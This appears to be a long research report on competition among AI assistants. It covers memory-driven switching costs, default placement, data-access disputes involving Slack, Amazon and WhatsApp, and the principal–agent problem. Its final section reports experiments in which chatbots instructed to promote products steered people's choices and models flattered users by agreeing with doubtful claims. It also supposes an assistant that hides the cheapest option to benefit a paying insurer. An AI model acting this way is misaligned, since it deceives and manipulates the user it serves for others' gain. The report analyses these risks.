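*MindfulAgents* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people choose to stay. The researchers randomly assigned 91 people to either a personalised meditation system or a static one. In the two weeks after the standard course, when people could practise as much as they liked, the personalised group averaged 0.94 sessions a day and the static group 0.40. The personalised system seems to have differed in more than its memory, so it's hard to know how much stored context contributed to this large difference.

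Other long studies can't show whether accumulated context makes switching costly. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion agent for 14 days. Users' opening descriptions got about 3% shorter each day, while they rated the agent slightly more helpful and used it about as often. The agent's memory may have saved them some explaining, but they had also become familiar with how it responds. *MemUse* (2026) ran for four months and randomly varied the type of memory from one session to the next. This is a sensible way to compare answers, but every user had a mix of memory types, so the study can't show whether memory makes users less likely to leave.

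No published experiment appears to have given memory to some users of a commercial assistant, withheld it from others and counted how many left. Developers could easily run one. OpenAI may already have useful data, because its June 2026 memory system went to paying users in the United States before anyone else. Comparing how many people cancelled in the United States and in other countries, before and after the launch, would be a good start.

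Surveys haven't shown whether accumulated context makes it harder to switch assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, states that it does, but the paper's survey of 1,999 American users didn't test the claim. Zou works at the company Profound. People whose main assistant was Gemini reported the lowest switching costs, which fits poorly with the claim given how much data Google holds, though many of them may never have connected their email or photos. Economists have found negligible switching costs in web search, but this may not apply to assistants, because a search engine doesn't depend on its users having explained a project to it.

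### How much context would a user really lose?

Some of what Ruth would leave behind isn't worth keeping. Once her brother has found an apartment, notes about Columbus are a nuisance. *Less is More* suggests that older purchases may be poor predictors of what someone wants now, and in *MoF*, the 128 interactions that worked best were the most recent ones. If most of the value comes from the past month, a new assistant needs only about a month to catch up, even if the old one has stored years of chats. An allergy stays relevant for much longer, but a user can tell the new assistant about it in seconds.

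Ruth could also connect her email and files to the new assistant, which could then read the same lease and messages. Moure and colleagues argue that open protocols such as MCP make this much easier, but say that Slack, Reddit and Facebook restrict outside access.

Answering questions can also make an assistant seem personalised. The survey in Akbulut and colleagues' trial took a median of 26 minutes, worth about $8.70 at the rate the researchers paid participants. The chatbot that used the answers seemed at least as personalised as the one with memory (0.79 standard deviations above the control, compared with 0.67). Neither seemed more useful than the control, however, so the trial only shows that people can quickly recreate the feeling that an assistant knows them.

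Conversations with the old assistant and the conclusions it drew from them are harder to replace. Import tools can move some of this as text, but text may not be the most valuable form. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred answers from models fine-tuned on users' preferences to answers from models given information about the user in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which Ruth can't paste into a rival product. Hagiu raises a similar concern about businesses, whose customised models improve as employees use them. If developers started fine-tuning assistants for individual users, Ruth's position would be closer to the $51.20 case than the $3.20 one.

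People who already use several assistants lose less by switching. If Ruth's second assistant has half the value of her context, switching to it costs her $5 instead of $20. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) infers that switching costs are low from a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, only 17.6% of whom used a single platform. That goes too far, because someone who uses three assistants hasn't necessarily stopped using any of them.

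In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% chose different main assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding but for only 7% of users overall. A programmer might keep everything about her code in Claude and everything else in ChatGPT. If she moved her coding to ChatGPT, she would be starting almost from scratch, even though she already uses it.

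## How strongly do default settings decide which assistant people use?

An assistant can learn about people only once they use it, and many start with one that is already on their phone or computer. Experiments with search engines show that people can stay with a default for months, partly because they never try the alternatives. No one appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI assistants. Surveys suggest that people are more likely to try an assistant if it is the default, but that many still do most of their work in another one.

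### Paying Google users to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Google has about 90% of the world's web searches. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop computer users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension for two months and passed the other checks. About 96% started with Google, and the rest with Microsoft's Bing.

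The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which default search engine they wanted and guided them through the settings | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose a default | About a third of those who switched for $10 kept Bing |
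| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing after two months |

The active choice group had only 149 Google users, so the 1.2% is about two people. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, but even that wouldn't threaten Google. Of the few Bing users asked to choose, 14% moved to Google, so making everyone choose could help the market leader.

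Many people cared little about which search engine they used. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31%, and $10 raised it to 64%. Others cared a lot, since even $25 raised it only to 74%.

The people who kept Bing after the two-week trial had faced the same choice as the active choice group, with the same help. The main difference was that they had already used Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Economists call a product like this an experience good, because people can't judge it well until they have used it.

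In the default change group, 81% accepted the $10. Of these, 66% were using Bing after one week and 60% after two, although the payment covered only two days. When the researchers later asked people why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing.

Comparing the two paid groups helps distinguish people who kept using Bing because they forgot to switch back from people who kept using it because they liked it. A month into the experiment, Bing had 40% of searches in the default change group and 22% in the switch bonus group, counting people who had turned down the money. The switch bonus group had been paid to use Bing for longer, but fewer of them stayed with it, because the researchers had asked them to choose again. Much of the 18-point difference therefore comes from people who would have gone back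 to Google if someone had asked them to choose.

### Switching costs and inattention

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much each obstacle contributes to Google's share. In their model, the share of people who use the search engine that isn't their default is

s = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − k)

φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default. Δ is how much better or worse the other search engine seems to users, and k is the cost of switching, spread over the time they expect to use it. Among people who do reconsider, S is the fraction who would switch given Δ and k.

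The estimated switching cost was close to nothing, at 0.4 cents per two weeks. Even so, an estimated 34% of people (φ, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 41%) keep the default because they never think about it. The other 66% have an 82% chance of noticing and reconsidering their default in any two-week period.

The median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after trying it. This small difference of 21 cents is enough to change many people's choice of search engine, because so many are close to indifferent.

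### What different policies would do

The researchers then simulated several policies for desktop search in the United States.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Average gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Everyone is attentive, well informed and able to switch for free | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users see a choice screen when they install the browser | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
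| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users see a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

An immediate choice screen does little because most Chrome users think they prefer Google and have never tested that belief. Making Bing the default for everyone cuts Google's share sharply, but it also leaves many inattentive people with a search engine they dislike. A delayed choice screen has people try Bing before they choose, which lowers Google's share by 15 points with almost no harm to users.

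To simulate data sharing, the researchers used Bing's records for 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how the results improved as more people searched for them. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate on the top result by a similar small amount. With Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

Even a larger improvement might win Bing few users. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. These participants rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, within the margin of error. The true fall could have been as large as 9 points, so the researchers reran the simulation with the strongest response consistent with their data. Data sharing still mattered much less than removing inattention and misperceptions. In the US case against Google, the court rejected choice screens and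 ordered Google to share some search data, the measure that had the smallest effect in these simulations.

The results on data sharing may not apply to user context, because the two kinds of data help different people. Search data from millions of people makes Bing slightly better for all its users, but people who never open Bing won't notice. When a user moves their own notes to a rival assistant, the benefit goes to someone who has already decided to try it.

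The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. It covers only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger, richer and better educated than American adults overall, and the data-sharing estimate depends on strong assumptions. The researchers also excluded people whose usual search engine differed from their browser's default, which left out some who had already bypassed a default.

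Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft provided the Bing data. A fourth, Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. These ties could bias the work in different directions, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the data.

### Browser choice screens in Europe

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required iPhones and Android phones to show browser choice screens under certain conditions. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025.

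The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other countries to estimate what would have happened without the screens. If Firefox use rose by 10% in the EU and fell by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be about 16%, because 1.10 ÷ 0.95 is about 1.16. This works only if Firefox use would have followed the same trend in both places without the screens. For example, a European advertising campaign that started at the same time would distort the result.

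From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would have been without the screens, and 12% higher on Android. The effect grew over time. On iPhones, it was about 12% in the first month, 57% in the ninth and 98% in the thirteenth, so a study that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of it.

Akesson and colleagues attribute the gap between the two systems mainly to who saw the screens. Apple showed one to existing iPhone users when they opened its Safari browser. A later version removed the "Not Now" button and appeared again for people still using Safari as their default. Android showed the screen mainly on new or reset phones, and only where Chrome was the default. Even after people chose another browser, Chrome usually kept its place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen. On iPhones with newer software, the chosen browser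 took Safari's place.

The researchers estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a screen. Limited exposure to the screen therefore explains much of the gap with iPhones, though perhaps not all of it. Firefox also had more than four times as many daily users on Android as on iPhones in the EU, so each new Android user raised the total by a smaller percentage.

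Mozilla has an interest in showing that choice screens work. It supplied the data, employs two of the seven authors, and funded an earlier project by four of the others. The data also cover only Firefox, so they can't show how much Safari and Chrome lost or how other small browsers did.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study found that asking people to choose "barely increases" Bing's share, while the other found that it more than doubled the use of Firefox on iPhones. Most of this disagreement comes from how the researchers express their results. In the active choice group, Bing went from 0.7% to 1.9% of searches by Google users, so its share rose by only 1.2 percentage points but almost tripled.

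If Firefox had 1% of iPhone browsing, an increase of 113% would take it to about 2.1%. During the study, Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple's mobile system across the EU, which has roughly 450 million people. Doubling such a small user base is very valuable to Mozilla but hardly noticeable to Apple. Both studies therefore fit the view that a choice screen can greatly help a small rival without changing who leads the market.

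The two results may still differ in size. Firefox was one of up to 12 browsers on the screen, so the total move away from Safari could have been larger than Firefox's gain. People may also have been more willing to choose Firefox than Bing if many iPhone users already knew Firefox from their computers, which would fit the finding that people are reluctant to choose a product they have never tried.

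The design of the choice screen also matters. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that measures against Google's default on Android phones reduced Google's share of mobile searches in the European Economic Area, Russia and Turkey, by amounts that varied with the policy. Allcott and colleagues describe the effect of the European choice screen as small.

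Earlier tests by DuckDuckGo, a rival search company, had suggested a much larger effect. *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* predicted that Google's mobile search share would immediately fall by 20% in the United States, 22% in Britain and 16% in Australia. DuckDuckGo based these predictions on showing 3,000 people in each country a menu of search engines on their phones. People may choose differently outside a test, and the forecast assumed that every smartphone user would see DuckDuckGo's preferred menu design.

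An experiment on iPhones could help settle how much of this carries over from computers to phones. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes the experiment, which has 15 groups, nine of them on iPhones. Some participants have to change their default search engine themselves, and others run a small program that changes it for them or shows a list of options. Some of the lists put Google last or leave it out. The researchers check after a delay whether people have kept the change. The paper gives no results because they were still collecting data.

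### Gemini on Android

Gemini on Android phones is the AI assistant most like a default search engine. Users can open it by holding the power button or saying "Hey Google", according to Google's *Gemini* page for Android users. PYMNTS found in a survey that 73% of Android owners and 49% of iPhone owners used Gemini, and it attributes the 24-point gap to default placement.

That is plausible, but nobody assigned the phones at random. People who buy Android phones may differ from other phone buyers in income, age and how much they already use Gmail and other Google products. Any of these could affect whether they try Gemini.

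Another survey suggests how much such differences might matter. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, based on 2,663 American consumers in April 2026, found that about 40% of Android users and 33% of iPhone users had used Copilot in the past year. That is a gap of 7 points, even though Copilot isn't the default assistant on either system. If differences between the owners also account for 7 points of Gemini's gap, placement could explain the remaining 17. This is only a rough estimate, because the two surveys covered different groups of people.

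ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern: 83% of iPhone users used it, compared with 65% of Android users. Gemini's placement may have kept some Android owners from trying ChatGPT, or iPhone owners may like ChatGPT more.

Google could answer this question better than any survey could. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 63% of users talk to the assistant, but not how many open it with the power button. An experiment would assign a different assistant to that button on some new Android phones and count how many of their owners still used it months later.

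### Copilot on Windows

Copilot's low usage seems to be evidence against strong default effects. Microsoft preinstalls it on Windows 11 and has put a Copilot key on new keyboards, yet only 17% of American adults use it, according to the Pew Research Center. Even at work, where Copilot is often the approved option, it came third in the April survey by PYMNTS. Among workers who use AI in their jobs, 73% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 47% Copilot.

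Zou's survey of American AI users shows how often people who try an assistant make it their main one. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main assistant as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
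| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Copilot and Claude have almost the same number of users in this survey, but Claude is more likely to be someone's main assistant, even though people have to seek it out. Meta AI is the least likely to be someone's main assistant, despite appearing inside WhatsApp and Instagram. Placement seems to be much more effective at getting people to try an assistant than at getting them to rely on it.

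Preinstallation may still have increased Copilot's use, even though that use is low. The effect is the difference between how many people use Copilot now and how many would use it if they had to find it themselves. If 5% would have found it themselves, preinstallation has more than tripled its use. Nobody knows the real figure, because Microsoft hasn't published a test in which some Windows computers came without Copilot.

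Other figures are just as hard to interpret. Daily users of the consumer Copilot app nearly tripled in a year, according to Microsoft figures in Windows Latest (2026), which credits preinstallation. But use of assistants was growing quickly everywhere. Only about 3% of Microsoft's 450 million business subscribers had the paid version of Copilot in January 2026, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). That share reflects what employers are willing to buy, so it is weak evidence about the effect of defaults.

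PYMNTS also looked at whether using an assistant at work leads people to use it at home. The difference was largest for Copilot, with personal use 10 points higher among people who had it at work than among others, compared with 4 points for ChatGPT. This resembles the search experiment, in which people who had used Bing for two weeks liked it more. But people who use Copilot at work might have chosen it anyway, and fewer than half of the Mac owners who used it at work also used it at home.

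Search defaults also work differently from a preinstalled app. Every search from a browser's address bar goes to the default search engine unless the user changes a setting, whereas someone who prefers ChatGPT to Copilot can open ChatGPT's website without changing anything in Windows. A power button that opens Gemini works more like the address bar, as does a button that summarises the email on the screen. If people come to use assistants mostly through such buttons, the findings about search defaults will become more relevant to assistants.

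### What memory could add to a default

The search experiment found three obstacles to leaving a default, which probably apply to assistants to different degrees. Lack of experience may matter less, since four in five people in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, but it is still an obstacle. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it.

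Where an assistant has its own button, inattention could matter as much as it does in search. The biggest difference is likely to be what users lose by switching. A search engine holds little that its users would miss, and people in the experiment could return to Google after two months without losing anything. Users of an assistant with a memory would have something to lose, which could discourage switching beyond the default effects that researchers have already measured. This is an inference from how the two products work, and no experiment has tested it.

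Even a small switching cost could affect which product people choose. In the search model, trying Bing makes users value it 21 cents more per two weeks, which raises the share of Chrome users who would choose it from 2.7% to 18%. A switching cost of the same size would cancel that gain. In the invented example from economic models of switching, Ruth loses $20 in value by moving to a rival. Spread over two years, this is about 38 cents per two weeks, more than enough to cancel the gain.

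If an import tool cut Ruth's cost to $3.20, that would come to only 6 cents. With that figure, the model still predicts that about 15% of Chrome users would choose Bing after a trial, so most of the gain remains. These numbers describe a choice between two search engines by people who, in many cases, hardly care which one they use. People who feel strongly about their assistant would be less sensitive to a few cents.

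There is a little direct evidence that people think this way. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, one participant kept using Gemini for his hobby because it already had information about his love of birds. "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo," he said, and spending a day teaching it would be too annoying. He is only one person, but he already knew about the alternative and was paying attention, so a choice screen would not have helped him.

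Some people do leave ChatGPT. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. The survey doesn't show how much context they had built up, so they may have been the people with the least context to lose.

*Models V. Markets*, a paper by scholars affiliated with ICLE, disputes that inertia explains why people stay with Google, arguing that a model based on inertia has difficulty accounting for the evidence from search engines, answer engines and related markets. Even if the paper is right about search, memory could still make a preset assistant hard to leave, because even people who choose carefully would have good reason to avoid losing months of saved context.

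Memory also makes the timing of a choice more important. Suppose Ruth's preset assistant becomes $0.40 a week more valuable as it learns about her, and a rival would learn at the same rate. Leaving would cost her $0.80 after two weeks, $5 after five weeks and $20 after ten. Her cost of leaving rises even when she isn't thinking about switching, whereas an inattentive Google user can switch after a year for almost nothing.

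A choice screen on the first day would avoid this problem, but Ruth would have to choose before she had tried anything. A delayed screen would first give her two weeks with a rival, as in the simulated policy that worked best for search. But the rival would also collect context about its users during those weeks, and some might stay to keep it even if they would otherwise have preferred the other assistant.

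## Can companies that hold email, work and shopping data shut rival assistants out?

Companies that hold this data can make a rival's assistant noticeably worse, but shutting it out completely is harder. Slack, a workplace messaging service, lets outside assistants search messages but stops most of them from keeping copies. Amazon has so far failed to get a lasting court order against an assistant that shops on its site. Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil have ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp.

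### How an owner can hold back a rival

Suppose Ruth asks an independent assistant to reorder the furnace filter she bought last winter. The size is in her order history, which is held by a shop that has its own assistant. The shop could refuse the rival access, or charge so much for it that the rival has to raise its prices. It could let the rival look up one order at a time but forbid it to store the results, so that the rival can't build up a record of Ruth's purchases. It could also give its own assistant a better search tool than it offers rivals.

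CERRE's *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (2024), which summarises a paper for the Brussels think tank, expects people to reach online services through AI agents. Agents could then steer demand and data away from the companies that control access today. A shop that blocks them may lose customers to one that doesn't, so blocking works best where customers find it hard to leave. For example, a company with ten years of messages in Slack is unlikely to switch just because its favourite search tool no longer works properly there.

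### Slack's limits on copying messages

Glean sells an assistant that searches all of a company's applications. It used to copy customers' Slack messages into a searchable index that it could organise and rank as it liked. In May 2025, Slack's owner, Salesforce, barred Glean and other outside apps from indexing, copying or storing Slack data long term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). The new terms applied to new apps immediately and to existing ones from June 30, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025).

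Slack also slowed some apps down. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. An app that a customer builds for its own use can make at least 50 requests a minute and fetch 1,000 messages per request. At these rates, the customer's app could read 10 million messages in 3 hours and 20 minutes, while the outside app would need 463 days. Marketplace apps kept their higher speeds, but the rules on storing data apply to them too.

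Slack's alternative is live search, in which an assistant sends a query, receives the matching messages and uses them in its answer. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids developers to store or copy the results or train models on them. Slack's documentation recommends giving search results to a language model as context, so National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) is too broad in describing the terms as a ban on any use of the data in language models.

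Live search makes Glean dependent on the quality of Slack's search engine. Slack's basic search looks for keywords and ignores synonyms, so a search for "revenue" misses a message about "profit". Search by meaning works only for customers whose Slack plan includes Slack's AI search. With an index, Glean could search every message by meaning itself. Now it can reorder Slack's results and combine them with those from other apps, but it can't find a message that Slack has missed. Glean's *Upgrade to Slack RTS* also lists a daily digest and messages sent to channels by email among the features its customers lose.

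Slack's stated reason is security. It warns that bulk copies can expose sensitive conversations and undermine controls such as private channel membership. This risk is real. An outdated index might still show an employee messages from a private channel they have left, and a break-in at Glean could expose many companies' conversations at once. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) presents live search as a way to get the benefits without large exports.

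But security doesn't fully explain the rule. Through a separate interface, Slack still gives outside tools bulk access for archiving, legal discovery and preventing data leaks, but not for AI search. Slack also reviews the apps in its marketplace for security, yet a reviewed app can't keep an index even if the customer wants it to. Salesforce has a commercial motive as well, since it sells AI tools that use the same messages. That motive is older than the new rules. The terms in Slack (2022) didn't ban storage but did forbid developers to use its interfaces to "replicate or compete with" Slack.

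Glean gave in and stopped using Slack's bulk interface on March 3, 2026. It now fetches messages live. Customers that want to continue long-term indexing need a documented exception from Slack, according to Glean's *Slack connector changes*.

General-purpose assistants have done better. In February 2026, Slack (2026) released its live search and an MCP server to outside developers. Slack lists Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini among the assistants that can connect, which gives them an official way to read workplace messages. The same policy opened Slack to some competitors while weakening the one that had relied most on its data.

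Salesforce has also raised the price of access to its main product, which holds companies' customer records. In *Fivetran vs. Salesforce Dispute*, Morgan (2025) reports that one executive said Salesforce asked for eight times the previous fee, and that the executive agreed because their company's product depended on the data. Salesforce says the increase is its only adjustment since the program began in 2016 and that its pricing is standard for the industry. Fivetran, which moves customer records into data warehouses and AI tools, refused to join the program. Slack doesn't charge for a place in its marketplace.

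### Office software and the employer's role

At work, the employer helps decide which assistants can connect. A Slack administrator has to approve an app before it can search public channels. For private channels and direct messages, the employee must also agree and can later withdraw consent. An employer can also build its own tool to read the company's messages at the faster rate. Slack (2025) clarified in October that the data access section of its terms applies only to third parties, which should reassure companies whose internal AI projects use old messages.

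An employer can't let Glean keep an index of the employer's own Slack messages, because Slack makes that decision. Customers who haven't negotiated their contracts are also exposed to later changes. National Law Review points out that Salesforce can change the terms by giving notice, and that customers accept the changes by continuing to use Slack.

The assistants that Microsoft and Google build into their office software are already available when an employee opens a spreadsheet. An outside assistant needs a connector to reach the file, or the employee has to upload it.

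Neither company has completely closed its office software to competitors. Slack's AI search can read Microsoft Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, according to The Letter Two's *Slack’s New AI Search Targets a Familiar Pain Point* (2025). Google's Gemini Enterprise can build a memory from a worker's Outlook email.

These links rule out a complete refusal, but they don't show that outsiders get equal access. For equal access, an outside assistant would also need search as good as Copilot's, a similar limit on requests and the same freedom to keep an index. Glean has an official connection to Slack, but it depends on Slack's search, works under Slack's rate limits and can't store what it finds.

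### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop for the user. When someone asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). If the user is logged in, the assistant can work inside an account that holds past orders, delivery addresses and payment details.

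Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch of its Comet browser that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use Amazon's site. Comet didn't send a label identifying its assistant as an AI agent, which Amazon could have used to block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. A federal judge ruled for Amazon in March 2026 and ordered a ban, but the appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

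On August 4, the appeals court threw out the order. The hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the judges concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange information with the user's computer but never directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers.

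Amazon had a helpful precedent from 2016, when the same court found the company Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But that decision was mostly about authorization, and the court assumed, without examining the question, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

Amazon gave two main reasons for the ban: Comet creates security risks, and it may not pick the best price or delivery option, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. The judges found the evidence for both weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Customers who chose to use the assistant might not blame Amazon for bad purchases.

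Perplexity says Amazon banned its shopping agent because Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show people advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon made about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an assistant that goes straight to the right product can skip the sponsored listings. In a brief that Mozilla joined, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that letting website owners police the tools people use would undermine competition. Amazon could be worried about both security and advertising, and the court didn't have to decide which mattered more.

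Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

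The ruling removes one legal claim Amazon could use, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to let assistants in. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so it could perhaps ban customers from using Comet in their accounts. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other claims the court left open, including interference with property or contracts and breaking through technical protections.

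The decision also depends on where the software runs. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit. An assistant that shops through a remote browser on its developer's computers makes such a connection, so it may not get the same protection. This could favour companies that already have a browser on many people's devices, such as Google, whose browser is by far the most popular.

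### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Companies use WhatsApp Business Solution to exchange messages with their customers. AI developers can also use it to offer an assistant that people message like any other contact. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms to exclude providers whose main service is an AI assistant, though a shop could still use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* reports that Meta justified the change by saying general-purpose chatbots fall outside the service's purpose and would take substantial resources to support.

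Meta's own assistant stayed in WhatsApp's search bar, and users couldn't remove it. Italy's competition authority had been investigating this since July 2025 as a possible case of tying, in which a company uses its strength in one product to push another. To prove tying, the authority must show that messaging and AI assistants are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users can't get WhatsApp without Meta AI, and that the arrangement could exclude competitors. EU authorities and courts have applied similar reasoning to Microsoft's media player, Google's apps on Android and Facebook Marketplace.

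The authority also worries that WhatsApp's huge user base could help Meta improve its assistant, which could keep people from trying others. Conversations with Meta AI appeared to help train Meta's models, though people's private messages to each other appeared to be excluded.

After the October change, the authority widened its investigation, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Brazil's competition authority did the same in early 2026, and the European Commission notified Meta that it might impose interim measures too. Interim measures are meant to protect competition during an investigation, so none of these steps was a final finding that Meta had broken the law.

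The developers excluded from WhatsApp wanted a place to talk to users, whereas Glean wanted access to existing messages. An assistant builds up context through conversation, so a developer that loses the channel also loses what it would have learned there. This mainly harms small companies such as Luzia and Zapia, which have no large distribution channels of their own, while ChatGPT and Copilot can reach people in other ways.

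ICLE doubts that putting Meta AI into WhatsApp does much damage, because Meta AI had less than 1% of the market in January 2026. If that is a share of web traffic, like ICLE's figures for ChatGPT, it leaves out conversations inside WhatsApp. Still, hardly anyone in Zou's survey relied mainly on Meta AI, which supports ICLE's view that placement alone doesn't win the market.

ICLE's doubt is more convincing about the search bar than about the ban, because a good rival can overcome a prominent button but not removal from the app. Meta's point about resources is also a weak reason for a complete ban, since Meta could charge chatbot developers for the extra load.

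### The case for integration

ICLE argues that regulators are too suspicious of companies that build assistants into their own products. A company that makes both can get them to work together better and avoid the cost of negotiating with outsiders. It can also avoid double marginalization, in which two companies each add a profit margin to the same product.

Suppose an email company charges an assistant's developer for access to email, the developer sells the assistant to the public, and neither has any other costs. At a price of $p a month, the assistant attracts 40 − p thousand subscribers. The email company earns most by charging the developer $20 a month per subscriber, and the developer then earns most by charging each subscriber $30 a month. If one company owned both products, it would earn most by charging subscribers $20 a month.

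| | Price per month | Subscribers | Combined monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | $30 | 10,000 | $300,000 |
| One company | $20 | 20,000 | $400,000 |

In this example, integration lowers the price for users and raises the company's profit. Both gains come from removing the developer's $10 margin. Competition among many similar assistants would push that margin towards zero, and the price would be close to $20 even without integration. If the market is as competitive as ICLE itself says, this benefit is small.

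The example also shows what worries critics. Once the email company sells its own assistant for $20, it can keep charging rivals $20 for access, so an equally good rival can't make a profit at the same price. Users get a cheaper assistant at first, but they may lose the competition that would have kept it improving.

ICLE's other main argument is that integration often helps companies that are behind. ChatGPT leads the market, and Google, Microsoft and Meta are using their existing products to catch up. Regulators who stop them may protect the leader. ICLE cites a US judge who refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome, reasoning that Google's competitors promote their own AI products in the same way.

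That is a good argument for letting Google put Gemini in Gmail, or letting Slack offer its own AI search. It is a much weaker argument for restricting competitors, because Slack could offer the same search and still let a competitor it has reviewed keep an index of messages. The security benefits are harder to keep without restrictions, because every extra copy of a company's messages also has to be protected. But Slack could set security standards for those copies, as it presumably must for the archiving tools it already allows.

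ICLE accepts that authorities should act against conduct that demonstrably excludes competitors, and disagrees with them mainly about how much evidence they need first. It thinks early intervention could discourage useful experiments in a fast-changing market, while the Italian authority was willing to suspend Meta's terms before finishing its investigation. The loss of user context is a reason to act early when a company cuts off a channel completely, because a later order can restore a rival's access but not the conversations it missed. This reason is weaker for Slack's rules, since the messages stay in Slack and Glean could index them later if Slack allowed it.

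## Does an assistant that knows a great deal about its user act in that user's interest?

Such an assistant can act in its user's interest, but users have few ways to tell when it doesn't. In experiments, chatbots instructed to promote certain products got most people to choose one of those products. Experiments also found that models agreed more readily with doubtful claims after reading a profile of the user. No one appears to have shown that ChatGPT or its main rivals secretly favour advertisers in their answers.

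### The problem of delegation

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find renter's insurance. It compares 40 policies and recommends three. She can read those three but won't check the other 37, because she wanted the assistant to save her that work. If an insurer paid the developer for sales, the assistant could leave out the cheapest policy and she would probably never know. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (Ruth) relies on an agent (the assistant) that knows more than she does and may serve other interests.

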